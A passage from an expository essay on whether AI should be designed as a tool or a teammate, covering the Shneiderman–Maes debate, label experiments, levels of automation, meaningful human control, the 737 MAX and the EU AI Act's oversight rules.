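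Ben Shneiderman debated this question with Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab at two conferences in 1997. *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) contains excerpts. Shneiderman defended direct manipulation, a style of design in which users see the objects they are working on, select them by pointing and can undo each small step. He showed a chart of 4,700 young offenders in Maryland that plotted their ages against the number of days officials took to decide on a treatment plan. Some odd lines looked like a bug, but when his team clicked on them, they found young people who had all arrived on the same day, from the same county and on the same drug charge, because of police raids. He doubted that anyone could program an agent to anticipate such patterns.

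Maes defended software agents, programs that learn a user's interests, take the initiative and keep running while the user does other things. One of her laboratory's agents, Letizia, watched which web pages a person read and looked ahead for others. Maes argued that direct manipulation suited the computers of the 1970s, when a trained user had put every file in its place. The web, however, was vast and changed constantly, and most of its users would not be professionals. She thought people with too much to do would have to delegate to software for the same reason they hire assistants.

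According to a press release from CHI 97 (1997), the second of the two conferences, supporters of direct manipulation believed that most people want "control and a sense of accomplishment". Shneiderman's main concern was responsibility. Maes pointed out that Shneiderman's autofocus camera was already a sort of agent, and a colleague was using it to photograph the debate. Almost all the pictures were unusable because the camera had focused on a poster behind the speakers. Shneiderman blamed himself for not explaining the camera, the photographer for using it without knowing how it focused, and perhaps the manufacturer for a design that gave too little feedback. The story supports Maes's point that he had been delegating to a machine without thinking of it that way, but it also supports his concern with responsibility, because he could find only people to hold responsible when the camera failed.

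### The case for tools

Shneiderman still makes responsibility central, writing in Issues in Science and Technology that people must be able to anticipate what automation will do because "they, not the machines, are responsible". A model can't lose a medical licence, pay compensation or go to prison. If a hospital describes its model as a member of the team, a patient who asks who made a decision may learn only that "the team" did.

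This is a good reason not to blame the software, but it doesn't settle which person should answer for a mistake. Horizon was a tool, and the Post Office blamed subpostmasters for Horizon's errors. Shneiderman's verdict on the camera is fairer because it includes the manufacturer and the person who handed over the camera without instructions among those responsible.

Another argument is that calling the machine a partner encourages people to trust it more than they should. We trust a colleague partly because she cares what happens to the patient and has a reputation to lose, but a model can produce equally reassuring sentences without either. *AI as Teammate or Tool?* (Samu, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on decision support, describes a "fluency trap" that often increases people's trust without improving their decisions.

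Oren Etzioni objects to calling AI a "partner". He told Communications of the ACM that the word leads people to treat AI as human, which he considers a mistake. He says people have to consider a human partner's feelings, but only the answers matter with an AI. He also warns that an AI's explanations may not reflect how it reached its answer, and that slightly rewording a question can turn an excellent answer into a terrible one. People would soon stop trusting a colleague whose answers varied this much, but a user who asks an AI each question only once would not see the variation.

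Etzioni still accepts that people and AI can have a "symbiotic relationship", which is Licklider's word. His opponents in the same article are closer to him than they sound, because they too want someone to check the output. Kartik Talamadupula, whose company sells software for mixed teams of people and AI, thinks an AI needs more autonomy to contribute fully to a team, but says that people can't yet fully trust language models. Karen Panetta of Tufts University calls it essential for people to partner with AI, but insists that a person must make every diagnosis.

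The last argument for treating the machine as a tool is that machines are useful because they differ from people. Lewis Mumford argued in *Technics and Civilization* (1934) that imitating people and animals had held back the design of machines. Aircraft became practical when inventors stopped trying to make the wings flap. Similarly, a chatbot that gives its findings one sentence at a time, as a colleague would, may be less helpful than a screen that shows 4,700 cases at once.

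Shneiderman applies this thinking in his book *Human-Centered AI* (2022), where he contrasts four popular images of AI with alternatives.

| Popular image | Shneiderman's alternative | Example of the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligent agent, which thinks and acts for its user | Supertool, which extends what its user can do | A map that shows several routes and lets the driver choose |
| Teammate, which works beside people as a colleague | Tele-bot, which a person steers, often from a distance | A surgical robot that follows the surgeon's hands |
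| Assured autonomy, in which a machine runs safely by itself | Control centre, where people monitor machines and can intervene | The rooms from which NASA runs its Mars rovers |
| Social robot, which looks or behaves like a person | Active appliance, which does a household job without seeming human | A dishwasher |

The pairs don't all raise the same issue. Replacing a social robot with an appliance mainly changes how a machine looks and behaves towards people, while replacing a teammate with a tele-bot changes who controls each movement. The tele-bot also offers little guidance on whether to believe a prediction, because a surgical robot doesn't give the surgeon a second opinion. A model that estimates the chance of cancer does, and the surgeon has to decide what to do when she disagrees with it.

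The alternatives also suit some users better than others. Shneiderman objects to household robots that would clear an older person's table, because he thinks they would erode the person's sense of agency. He would rather build a small dishwasher into the table or beside it, so that the person can slide the plates in. That design is better for someone who can lift a plate, but the robot might give back some independence to someone who can't.

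Shneiderman accepts that both approaches have value, and he doesn't want designers to use less automation. In his framework, a system can combine high automation with high human control, so a tool can still do a great deal by itself. He therefore disagrees with supporters of the partner approach mostly about how much initiative the machine should take and how it should interact with the people around it.

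### The case for partners

The serious case for treating the machine as a partner rests on what people need from one another when they work together, not on machines having feelings. Gary Klein and colleagues (2004) start from these needs in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player" in Joint Human-Agent Activity*. Team members must be able to predict one another's actions and redirect one another when plans change. They also need to share enough knowledge to understand a short message, and to commit to telling the others when they can no longer do their part.

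An autopilot can fly an aircraft well and still be a poor partner. Suppose ice is building up on one wing, and the autopilot keeps the aircraft level by steering harder and harder against the drag. The pilots notice nothing until the autopilot reaches its limit and disconnects, leaving them with an aircraft that is about to roll. A good human co-pilot would have mentioned much earlier that the controls felt wrong. Klein and colleagues want designers to build that kind of communication into machines, although hardly anyone thinks a simple tool such as a hammer needs it.

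Matthew Johnson and colleagues (2014) turned the idea into a design method in *Coactive Design*. Designers break a job into small steps and record whether the person or the machine can do each step alone and whether the other could help. Help is essential for some steps and optional but useful for others. For example, a robot could find a valve by itself, but a person looking at the camera picture can point to it in a second. The design then has to let each side see what the other is doing, predict what it will do next and influence it.

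Johnson's team used the method in a competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, in which operators guided a simulated robot through disaster-response tasks. The team came first out of 26. This shows that the method can work, though the team's programmers may have contributed as much to the win as its theory of teamwork. The method is also relevant to predictions. A radiologist and a model could divide the reading of a scan into steps, with each doing the steps it does best, though few of the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues analysed divided the work like this.

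A committee of the US National Academies reached a similar position in *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report for the US Air Force. It found the idea of a team useful because people and AI systems depend on each other's work, and because testing the AI alone doesn't show how well they will perform together. But the committee concluded that people should be in charge, for practical and ethical reasons. Teams can have leaders, so calling a machine a teammate doesn't have to mean giving it equal authority.

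People who favour treating machines as partners often compare them to search-and-rescue dogs. *Tools or Teammates?* (2023), a post on a forum for human factors specialists, gives both sides of the argument. Some researchers say machines can't be teammates because they lack good mental models and have little self-awareness. Others reply that dogs also lack human abilities but still work in teams with people. The comparison works up to a point. The dog detects what the handler can't, the handler decides where to dig, and the dog isn't legally liable for mistakes. But a handler spends years learning when a particular dog is likely to be wrong, whereas a software update can change a model overnight.

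Much of this dispute is about words. Klein and Johnson want machines that people can predict and redirect, and so does Shneiderman. The title of *Should we Make AI More Tool-like or Teammate-Like?* (2025), a set of essays in the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*, puts the issue well because it is about what designers should make rather than what AI really is. A designer can make an autopilot warn the pilot early, as a co-pilot would, without giving it a name and a friendly voice.

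*Beyond the tool vs. teammate debate* proposes treating the machine as a "sidekick" instead, like the companions of heroes in popular fiction. A sidekick does some work itself and helps the hero do the rest. The paper applies the idea to intelligence analysis, aircraft maintenance and missile defence, and reports that this led to design ideas that earlier approaches could not have produced. That claim is hard to establish without giving the same problems to designers who use other metaphors. "Sidekick" does make it clear that the machine ranks below the person, which "teammate" doesn't. But fictional sidekicks are also loyal, and users have no reason to assume that software is.

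### Do the labels change what people do?

If partner language invites unearned trust, people should treat the same system differently when someone calls it a teammate. *What's in a Name?* (Harris-Watson, Byun and Larson, 2026), published in *Human Factors*, reports three studies that tested part of this claim. The studies measured "mind perception", or how far people attribute mental abilities to something. They covered two kinds of ability, agency (such as planning and setting goals) and conscious experience (such as having feelings).

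The first study surveyed 751 American employees who used AI at work at least once a week. Those who saw their AI as a teammate tended to attribute more of a mind to it and to accept it more. A survey can't show whether people accept an AI because they see it as a teammate, or come to see it as one because it has been useful.

The other two studies were experiments in which students read about a newcomer joining their team. In the first, with 485 students, the newcomer was either a person or an AI, and the text called it either a "teammate" or a "support". Students gave the AI an average agency rating of 4.68 out of 7 when it was called a teammate and 4.35 when it was called a support, a difference that was just short of statistical significance. The label had no significant effect on how much conscious experience they attributed to it.

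The second experiment used a sharper contrast, between "teammate" and "tool", with 505 other students and only an AI newcomer. This time the word "teammate" increased both kinds of mind perception. The label had mixed effects on acceptance. Students who attributed more agency to the AI found it more useful, and through this route the label raised usefulness ratings by about 0.10. But among students who attributed equal amounts of mind to the AI, those who had read "teammate" rated its usefulness about 0.27 lower. The same pattern appeared in students' ratings of how easy the AI would be to work with and whether they intended to work with it.

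Harris-Watson and colleagues suggest that the label might also make people feel their jobs are threatened, and that a word like "support" or "assistant" may be safer. Their evidence for a hidden negative effect is fairly weak. The effect did not appear consistently across the three studies, and nobody in the two experiments used an AI. The researchers also assigned the label at random, but not how much of a mind students perceived in the AI, so other differences between students could distort the split into a positive and a negative effect.

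More importantly, the studies measured acceptance, and accepting a system more readily is only good if the system is right. A label that made radiologists like a model more could also make them miss more of its mistakes. In the best-known experiment that comes closer to measuring this, *Can Computers Be Teammates?* (1996), Clifford Nass, B. J. Fogg and Youngme Moon had 56 people work on a problem with a computer that gave its own suggestions. Participants who were told that they and the computer depended on each other for their results rated the computer's information more highly and changed their answers more to match it. A shared team identity alone had no such effect.

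This supports the worry about unearned trust, but people deferred to the computer because they had a shared stake in the result, not because it was called a "teammate". A hospital can create such a stake without using the word, for example by judging a doctor and a model on their joint accuracy. The experiment did not test whether participants accepted more wrong advice than right advice.

In *Almost Human* (2016), Ewart de Visser and colleagues gave people advice from a computer, a humanlike character or a person, and made the advice less reliable as the task went on. Trust held up better when the adviser was more humanlike. That is helpful after a single unlucky error, because people often abandon a good system too quickly, but it is dangerous when a system has become worse. In *Do as AI say*, by contrast, wrong advice misled doctors whether it seemed to come from a person or an AI.

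None of these experiments isolates how the label affects people's ability to catch errors. Researchers could easily test this directly by repeating Dratsch and colleagues' mammogram experiment, but telling half of the radiologists that the suggestions come from a "tool" and the other half that they come from a "teammate". They could then compare how many wrong suggestions each group accepts. Until someone does this with professionals, the claim that the word "partner" makes people overlook errors is plausible but unproven.

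### A disagreement between a doctor and a model

A metaphor for AI is more useful if it helps people settle disagreements with it. In *Faulty Tools or Disruptive Teammates?*, Matthews, Cumings and colleagues (2026) propose that the kind of conflict a person has with an AI depends on how they think of it. Someone who thinks of it as an advanced tool will see a disagreement as a technical problem about evidence and methods, while someone who thinks of it as humanlike may see it as unsupportive or overstepping its role, much as people see a colleague they are quarrelling with.

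They illustrate the technical kind with the psychologist Egon Brunswik's lens model, in which a judge can't observe the truth directly and has to infer it from several cues, giving each a weight. Suppose a woman arrives at a hospital with chest pain. A doctor and a model each score three findings from 0 to 10, multiply each score by a weight of their own, and add up the results. The hospital admits anyone with a total of 4 or more.

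| Finding | Score | Doctor's weight | Model's weight | Effect on the doctor's total compared with the model's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood test | 2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | −0.6 |
| Heart tracing | 1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.1 |
| Description of the pain | 8 | 0.5 | 0.1 | +3.2 |
| Total | | 4.8 | 2.3 | +2.5 |

The doctor would admit the patient, while the model recommends sending her home. The calculation shows that this difference comes almost entirely from how much weight each gives to her description of the pain. The hospital can investigate this by checking how well such descriptions have predicted heart attacks in past patients. Real doctors don't use explicit numerical weights, but researchers can estimate them from a doctor's past decisions.

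If the doctor thinks of the model as a colleague, she may instead feel that it is ignoring what the patient said. Matthews and colleagues argue that logic alone won't settle such conflicts, and that designers may need AI systems that can discuss the disagreement and help reach a compromise. They cite a study in which fighter pilots collaborated better with an automated teammate that communicated benevolently. They also point out that people have often handled conflict by ignoring the machine, which wastes its good advice.

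They call the theory preliminary, and its emphasis on compromise calls for caution. If the doctor and the model settle on the midpoint between their scores, the patient's score is 3.55 and she goes home, which is the same result as following the model alone. A model that is good at conversation could also talk a doctor out of a correct diagnosis. In a case like this, looking for more evidence would usually be better, for example by keeping the patient for a few hours and repeating the blood test.

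The metaphors give different answers about what the doctor and the model owe each other.

| Metaphor | Who must give reasons? | Who decides? | Who answers for the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | The doctor, to the patient | The doctor | The doctor for how she used it, the hospital for choosing it, the maker for its defects |
| Partner | The doctor and the model, to each other | Unclear, unless the team has a leader | In practice only people and organisations, though "the team" can obscure this |
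| Sidekick | Mainly the model, to the doctor | The doctor | Mainly the doctor |

Calling the model a "tool" makes it clearest who has authority and responsibility, but it leads people to expect too little of the model. Nobody expects a thermometer to give reasons, but a doctor who gets only the number 2.3 can't tell whether the model left out the patient's pain or included it and gave it little weight. "Partner" is better here because colleagues who disagree normally have to explain themselves. The doctor would also have to state her reasons, which might expose a weak hunch. "Sidekick" combines a helpful machine with a doctor in charge, but she would get most of the blame even if the model misled her, a problem Elish calls the "moral crumple zone".

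A hospital can set rules for using a machine learning model without choosing between "tool" and "partner". It can require the model's output to include the factors behind each score, leave the decision to the doctor, and hold the manufacturer liable for faults the doctor could not have discovered. These rules would work equally well whatever the staff called the software. The name matters more in an organisation without such rules, because people then have to guess from it what the machine can do and who is in charge.

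### Agents that work unattended

In the chest pain case, the model gives an answer and takes no further action. The AI agents of 2026 can work for hours without anyone watching. A user sets a goal, such as fixing a fault in a bank's loan software, and the agent breaks it into steps, runs programs, reads the results and chooses its next step. These agents are much closer to what Maes described in 1997 than to anything Shneiderman showed on screen.

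An important reason to still call these agents tools is that people and companies have to answer for what they do. An agent that deletes the bank's records can't compensate the customers. But the word "tool" also suggests that the user controls each action and sees its effect, as in direct manipulation. Someone who reads a summary at the end of the day has seen almost none of the agent's actions and may be unable to undo some of them. Etzioni asks whether people will be able to reverse what an AI does for them, such as charging a credit card.

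A user who checks only the final result of an agent's long task in effect treats every earlier prediction as correct. A loan officer can consider a model's prediction before acting on it, but an agent constantly makes smaller predictions, for example that a file is out of date or that a test failed for a harmless reason, and acts on them immediately. Suppose an agent takes 200 steps and has a 99.5% chance of getting each one right, independently of the others. The chance that it makes no mistakes is $0.995^{200}$, or about 37%. This doesn't mean that most long tasks fail, because agents can correct some of their own errors and many errors do no harm.

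Shneiderman's best answer would probably be the control centre. Radio signals take minutes to reach Mars, so NASA's operators can't steer a rover in real time. They send it a plan, let it do some of the work alone and examine the results before sending the next plan. The rover shows that a machine can act unattended for hours while people still treat it as a tool. However, NASA has a large team of specialists for each rover, while companies want agents largely so that one person can supervise many of them. An employee with 20 agents can't examine each one's work as closely as NASA examines a rover's.

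Maes's comparison with a travel agent may therefore be more helpful than either "tool" or "partner". A customer gives a travel agent a budget and some dates, and expects a call if nothing suitable is available. Similarly, a bank could let an agent change test software freely but require a person's approval before it touches customer accounts. The comparison fails where it relies on the travel agent's motives. A travel agent who overspends may lose her job and reputation, which gives her a reason to respect the budget. A software agent has no such stake, so the bank has to enforce the limits by restricting what the agent can access.

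Klein's requirements suit this kind of delegation well, even if people dislike calling the agent a "teammate". An agent that works alone for six hours has to show its progress, accept new instructions partway through and report when it can't do what the user asked. Licklider left very rare situations to people, but his operators were sitting at the machine when they arose. A person who has gone home can deal with a rare situation only if the agent recognises it and stops.

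## Can people keep control of a highly automated system?

Anyone who leaves an AI agent to work overnight gives up some control over it, and engineers long assumed that automation always reduces human control. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, studying remotely operated underwater vehicles at MIT, described ten ways to divide a decision between a person and a computer. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (Shneiderman, 2020) gives a widely used summary of their list.

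| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto before it acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and itself determines whether to inform the person |
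| 10 | Acts alone and ignores the person |

A bank's credit model could work at almost any of these levels, and the loan officer seems to lose some control with each step up. At level 4 the model recommends refusing a loan, at level 6 it refuses unless the officer objects within an hour, and at level 10 nobody at the bank can stop it.

But the list mixes how much the computer does with how much it tells people and whether they can stop it. Suppose an officer using a level 5 model has to approve 400 decisions in an eight-hour day, which leaves 72 seconds for each. At another bank, a level 7 model refuses applicants automatically but sends the officer its reasons, and she has a month to reverse any refusal. The second officer may well have more control, even though her bank's model is more automated.

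Sheridan himself remarked in 2000 that people had taken the levels of automation more seriously than expected. In a 2012 report, the US Defense Science Board called them unproductive as a basis for planning research. The car industry still uses the idea in its six levels, which run from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full autonomy).

### Control and automation as separate choices

Shneiderman replaces the single scale with two, one for human control and one for automation, so a design can be high or low on each.

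| | Low automation | High automation |
|---|---|---|
| High human control | Bicycle, piano | Digital camera, lift |
| Low human control | Mousetrap, land mine | Airbag, pacemaker |

A phone camera sets the focus and exposure and compensates for shaking hands. It also previews the picture, so a user who sees it focusing on a bush can tap the screen to focus on the person behind it instead. The photographer at the 1997 debate missed the same kind of mistake.

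Shneiderman wants this combination of high control and high automation for complex tasks that people don't yet understand well, but not for every task. People ride bicycles and play the piano partly for the pleasure of mastering them, and a machine that took over would take away that pleasure.

An airbag has to inflate within a few hundredths of a second, but a driver needs about a second to react, so requiring her approval would make it useless. A pacemaker has to keep working while its owner sleeps. Shneiderman accepts that such devices should act alone if manufacturers test them extensively and monitor them in use. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge is stricter in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), arguing that if a process can fail within seconds, its designers need a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. If they can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable,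 they shouldn't build the process.

People can let an airbag act alone without treating it as infallible. The US road safety regulator estimates that airbags killed more than 290 people in low-speed crashes between 1990 and 2008, mostly in cars built before 1998. Manufacturers responded with gentler airbags and sensors to detect small passengers, and regulators let some owners fit an off switch. Through these changes, people decided before a crash when and how an airbag would inflate.

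Shneiderman also warns against both excessive automation, which leaves people unable to correct a machine's mistakes, and excessive human control, which leaves nothing to stop people from making deadly mistakes of their own. Engineers prevent some human mistakes with interlocks, which block an action in conditions that would make it dangerous. Some cars won't start if the driver's breath contains too much alcohol. On many aircraft, pilots can reverse the engines' thrust only once sensors in the landing gear show that the aircraft is on the ground.

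But an interlock relies on a machine's judgement, which can also be wrong. In 1993 a Lufthansa aircraft landed on a wet runway in Warsaw, and its computers took about nine seconds to register that it was on the ground. Until then the pilots could not use reverse thrust or the wing panels that help slow an aircraft. The aircraft ran off the runway and two people died. The interlock was still sensible, since reversing an engine in flight can destroy an aircraft, but in this case the pilots were right and could not override it.

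### Four ways to control a morphine pump

Shneiderman illustrates the framework with four designs for giving pain relief to patients who have had surgery or have severe cancer.

| Human control | Automation | Design |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | A drip delivers a fixed amount of morphine at regular intervals |
| Low | High | A machine varies the dose by time of day, the patient's activity and readings from body sensors |
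| High | Low | The patient squeezes a trigger to get a dose, within fixed safety limits |
| High | High | The patient squeezes a trigger, and the pump uses sensors and machine learning to choose a safe dose |

The fixed drip will give some patients too much and others too little. The machine that varies the dose by itself can adapt, but its sensors don't measure how much pain the patient feels. The patient knows that best, which is the main reason to give her a trigger.

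She could also take an overdose, so the simple trigger pump limits her doses. After each dose, it won't deliver another for a lockout period of typically 6–10 minutes, and it caps the total over one to four hours. If each squeeze delivers 1 mg and the lockout lasts six minutes, she could take about 10 mg an hour, or 40 mg in four hours, unless a four-hour cap of, say, 30 mg stopped her earlier. Having to squeeze the trigger also provides some protection, because a patient who has had too much morphine tends to fall asleep and stop squeezing. This fails if a well-meaning relative squeezes it for her.

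The most advanced design adds explanations of how the pump works and why it limits the dose. It also adds a control centre where hospital staff monitor hundreds of pumps, deal with failures and collect data to improve the next model.

The advanced pump is probably the best of the four designs, but it's a weaker example of high control than Shneiderman suggests. With the simple pump, the patient's squeezes determine how much morphine she gets, up to a fixed limit. With the advanced pump, she can ask for more, but an algorithm chooses the dose. She has arguably lost some control, while the hospital staff have gained some. A single axis for "human control" doesn't show this shift because it treats everyone involved as one group. The same problem would arise at a bank whose managers could adjust every setting of a credit model while its loan officers could only read out the result.

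### Interfaces for keeping control

To combine high control with high automation, Shneiderman recommends interfaces that always show people the state of what they are controlling. People should be able to act in quick, small, reversible steps, and the system should respond visibly to each one. It should also show its progress and report when it finishes.

A lift is highly automated, but passengers still feel that they are operating it. Software coordinates several lifts, and safety systems stop them from falling. The button lights up when someone presses it, a display shows which floor the lift has reached, and a tone sounds when it arrives. Firefighters can override the normal controls.

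These principles are harder to apply to a prediction. Someone who sets a thermostat to 20 degrees can feel whether the room is getting warmer, but a loan officer who sees a default risk of 0.3 may not find out for years whether the prediction is right. Even if the interface shows the state of the model perfectly, she may still be unable to judge the borrower.

Making decisions reversible helps more because it gives people time to discover an error. A bank can grant a loan it wrongly refused last week, although the applicant may have lost the house she wanted to buy. The police can release a man arrested after a false facial recognition match, but they can't undo the 30 hours he spent in custody. An organisation that can't tell which predictions are wrong can at least avoid using them to take actions it can't reverse.

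### The Boeing 737 MAX

Shneiderman's main example of excessive automation is MCAS, software on the Boeing 737 MAX. It pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high, and it relied on only one sensor at a time. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, the sensor gave false readings, and the software repeatedly pushed the nose down until the aircraft crashed. All 346 people on the two flights died.

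Shneiderman says the designers believed their system could not fail, so they left it out of the pilots' manual, and pilots received no training in switching to manual control. If he is right, this is a clear case of people treating a machine's output as infallible, with terrible results.

In 2019 the US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing had considered that MCAS might activate wrongly, but had assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct the problem. Boeing's tests didn't reproduce the many other alarms that a faulty sensor would set off at the same time. Boeing also had a financial reason to keep training short. A committee of the US House of Representatives reported in 2020 that Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if its pilots needed simulator training.

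Boeing relied on pilots to keep control but didn't give them what they needed to do so. This is more worrying than overconfidence in a machine, because an organisation can admit that its system might fail and still do little about it if it expects someone else to step in.

Telling pilots about the problem was not enough either. After the Lion Air crash, Boeing reminded airlines of the procedure for switching off the motors that MCAS used. The Ethiopian pilots switched them off, but by then the aircraft was flying so fast that they couldn't move the controls by hand. They apparently turned the motors back on, after which MCAS pushed the nose down again and the aircraft crashed.

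### The ironies of automation

Bainbridge had identified this kind of problem 35 years earlier. She studied mainly industrial plants, where automatic systems controlled a process and an operator took over if something went wrong. She pointed out that designers often automate a job because they consider people unreliable, then leave people the parts that are too hard to automate.

Taking over from an automated system is difficult partly because skills fade without use. Experienced operators can move a process smoothly to a new setting, while beginners overshoot and have to correct. After years of only watching, experienced operators may perform like beginners. They also need more skill than normal, because they take over when something unusual is happening. The pilots of Air France Flight 447 faced this problem when their autopilot disconnected.

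An operator also needs to know what the process has been doing. Bainbridge noted that people who controlled plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the current state of the process. Someone who takes over in an emergency doesn't have that time.

People can't be relied on to watch an automated system constantly. Bainbridge cites research showing that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can alert them to problems, but somebody then has to notice if the alarm fails. Some plants made operators write down readings to keep them attentive, but people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

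The vigilance problem applies to predictions too. Suppose a credit model makes one serious error in every 1,000 applications and an officer reviews 100 a day. She will see a serious error about once every two working weeks, and checking the other 999 applications will achieve nothing. Unlike a plant operator, she has a new file to read each time, and the situation doesn't get worse while she thinks. The problem is probably most severe where failures are rare and develop quickly.

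Bainbridge's most serious objection is that if a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator can't reliably check those decisions. She calls this "an impossible task". A loan officer who reviews a model's predictions faces the same task, except when the officer knows of a "broken leg", a relevant fact that the model doesn't take into account.

Shneiderman concedes that the loss of skills and vigilance remains a difficult question for his approach. Bainbridge suggests partial remedies. Operators could control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on simulators. Automatic systems should fail obviously, because one that compensates for a growing fault can hide it until it is too late to recover. If people have to check a computer's decisions in detail, it should use methods and a pace they can follow, even if this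 makes it less efficient.

Each of these remedies costs money or slows the system down. Simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen, so operators have to learn general strategies as well as set responses. Bainbridge observes that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice. A company that automates to save on staff is unlikely to want to make that investment.

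People are not mainly a source of error. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), which builds on Bainbridge's work, argues that engineers too often try to eliminate variation in how people work, although their solutions depend on people's ability to adapt. The day before the Lion Air crash, a different crew flew the same aircraft with the same fault. They had not heard of MCAS either, but they worked out that they should switch off the motors and landed safely. Their success doesn't make the design acceptable, but if they had had no way to intervene, those passengers would have died too.

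High automation and high human control are therefore compatible in principle, but people lose control unless somebody maintains it. It is hard to say how often organisations achieve both, because there is no agreed way to measure control. Shneiderman calls for objective measures. One possibility is to introduce known faults safely and count how many of them people correct before they would cause harm. If a bank's officers caught 30 of 100 planted errors, the bank would know that its override button gave them much less control than its procedures implied.

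### What makes human control meaningful?

Campaigners and governments faced a similar problem in debating weapons that select and attack targets by themselves. Many agreed that people should keep "meaningful human control" over them, but disagreed about what that meant. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, trace the term to a 2013 report by the campaign group Article 36 and say it still has no universally accepted definition.

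Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) give the most influential philosophical account of human control in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They explain that having a person "in the loop" isn't enough. Someone who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on is part of the process, and may even perform its last step, but has no real control over the result. A person may also lack the information or mental capacity to respond well, or misunderstand what the system can do.

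Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account of meaningful human control adapts a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. In that theory, people are responsible for an action if it comes from a decision-making process that is their own and responds to reasons. The account turns this into two conditions that any system under meaningful human control must meet.

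The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. Suppose a bank wants to refuse only people who are unlikely to repay. If its model penalises applicants for typing their names in capital letters, it fails this condition because the bank wouldn't accept that as a reason, even if the pattern helps to predict default. The model also fails if a signed contract for a new job should change an applicant's score but doesn't.

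The tracing condition requires that people can trace the outcome to at least one person involved in designing or operating the system. *Many roads lead to Rome*, an interview study of doctors' attitudes to decision-support software, explains that this person needs a proper moral understanding of the system. A manager who approves a credit model without knowing what it was trained on would not meet this requirement.

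*Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* supports Shneiderman's claim that high automation and high control can go together. It explains that control depends less on operating a machine directly than on how well the machine's behaviour follows people's reasons and intentions. A self-driving car could therefore be under meaningful human control while nobody is steering, and a driver who is holding the wheel may lack that control if she doesn't understand what the car will do next.

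However, the account makes it easy to overlook the person who needs control most. If an engineer at Boeing had understood MCAS perfectly, that would have helped to satisfy the tracing condition, but it would not have helped the pilots. The tracking condition also leaves open whose reasons count, a question that *Many roads lead to Rome* raises. A bank may want to avoid any risk of default, while an applicant wants her circumstances considered, and a model can't fully satisfy both.

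More recent work has not settled these questions. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* describes the concept as still vague and contested in law, and warns that involving a person guarantees little when a system works far beyond human speed and scale. Liu and Xu propose letting AI make routine, low-risk decisions alone, requiring human supervision for moderate risks and leaving high-risk decisions to people. This is a reasonable starting point for loans and diagnoses, but the time people have to decide matters as much as the risk, and the proposal fails for pacemakers, which are high-risk but have to act alone.

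Liu and Xu's other, more useful requirement is that human choices must actually shape the outcome. If a doctor rejects an AI diagnosis, the system has to let her change it and then act on the change. Xu similarly insists that people keep leadership and final authority when they work with AI. But final authority only gives people the right to decide. The pilots of the 737 MAX had that right but lacked the time and information to use it.

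### Can oversight rules make things worse?

Governments often respond to concerns about an algorithm by requiring a person to supervise it. The policy researcher Ben Green examined 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argues that people usually can't provide the oversight these policies require, and that the policies therefore legitimise flawed systems. An agency can adopt a questionable algorithm, reassure the public that a human makes the final decision, and blame that human when something goes wrong.

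The Dutch childcare benefits affair fits this argument. The tax authority could say that a human was in control, even though its officials checked the model's choices without knowing the reasons for them.

Green wants an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to provide evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. He then wants the public to be able to review this justification, and a democratic process to approve it before the agency uses the system. He doesn't conclude that governments should remove people from decisions.

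One objection is that imperfect oversight still catches some errors. The radiologists in Chen's mammogram study still found some of the cancers that the AI tool missed. A person can also listen to a benefit claimant, which has value even if it doesn't improve accuracy. These are good reasons to keep human review, but they don't resolve Green's complaint that governments use that review to justify approving systems they would otherwise have to reject.

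A more practical objection is that testing oversight is slow and laboratory results may not apply to real offices. An agency can largely avoid the second problem by testing its own staff on its own past cases, some with planted errors, under their normal workload. If the staff miss most of the errors, the agency should improve the model or the working conditions before launching the system, or abandon it. Testing would delay some useful systems, but a few months of it would have cost little compared with Robodebt.

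### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems. These include many systems for assessing people's creditworthiness, choosing job applicants and deciding on public benefits. In the European Commission's amended text, *Article 14* requires providers, the companies that develop such systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

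As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee a system must be able to:

- understand what it can and can't do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour
- remain aware that they may rely on its output too much (automation bias)
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

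A separate article requires the organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

These rules require much more than putting a person in the loop. Under the law, no high-risk prediction should be final, since somebody must always be able to override it. But Article 14 gives people powers and does much less to ensure that they can use them. A right to override doesn't help a loan officer who has 72 seconds per application, and the organisation that sets her workload is usually not the company that designed the software.

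The AI Act's provision on automation bias is particularly weak. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that providers only have to enable people to "remain aware" of the bias, the only psychological bias the Act names. Being aware of the bias may not help much, since wrong advice seems to have misled even some of the AI-trained doctors in the trial by Qazi and colleagues.

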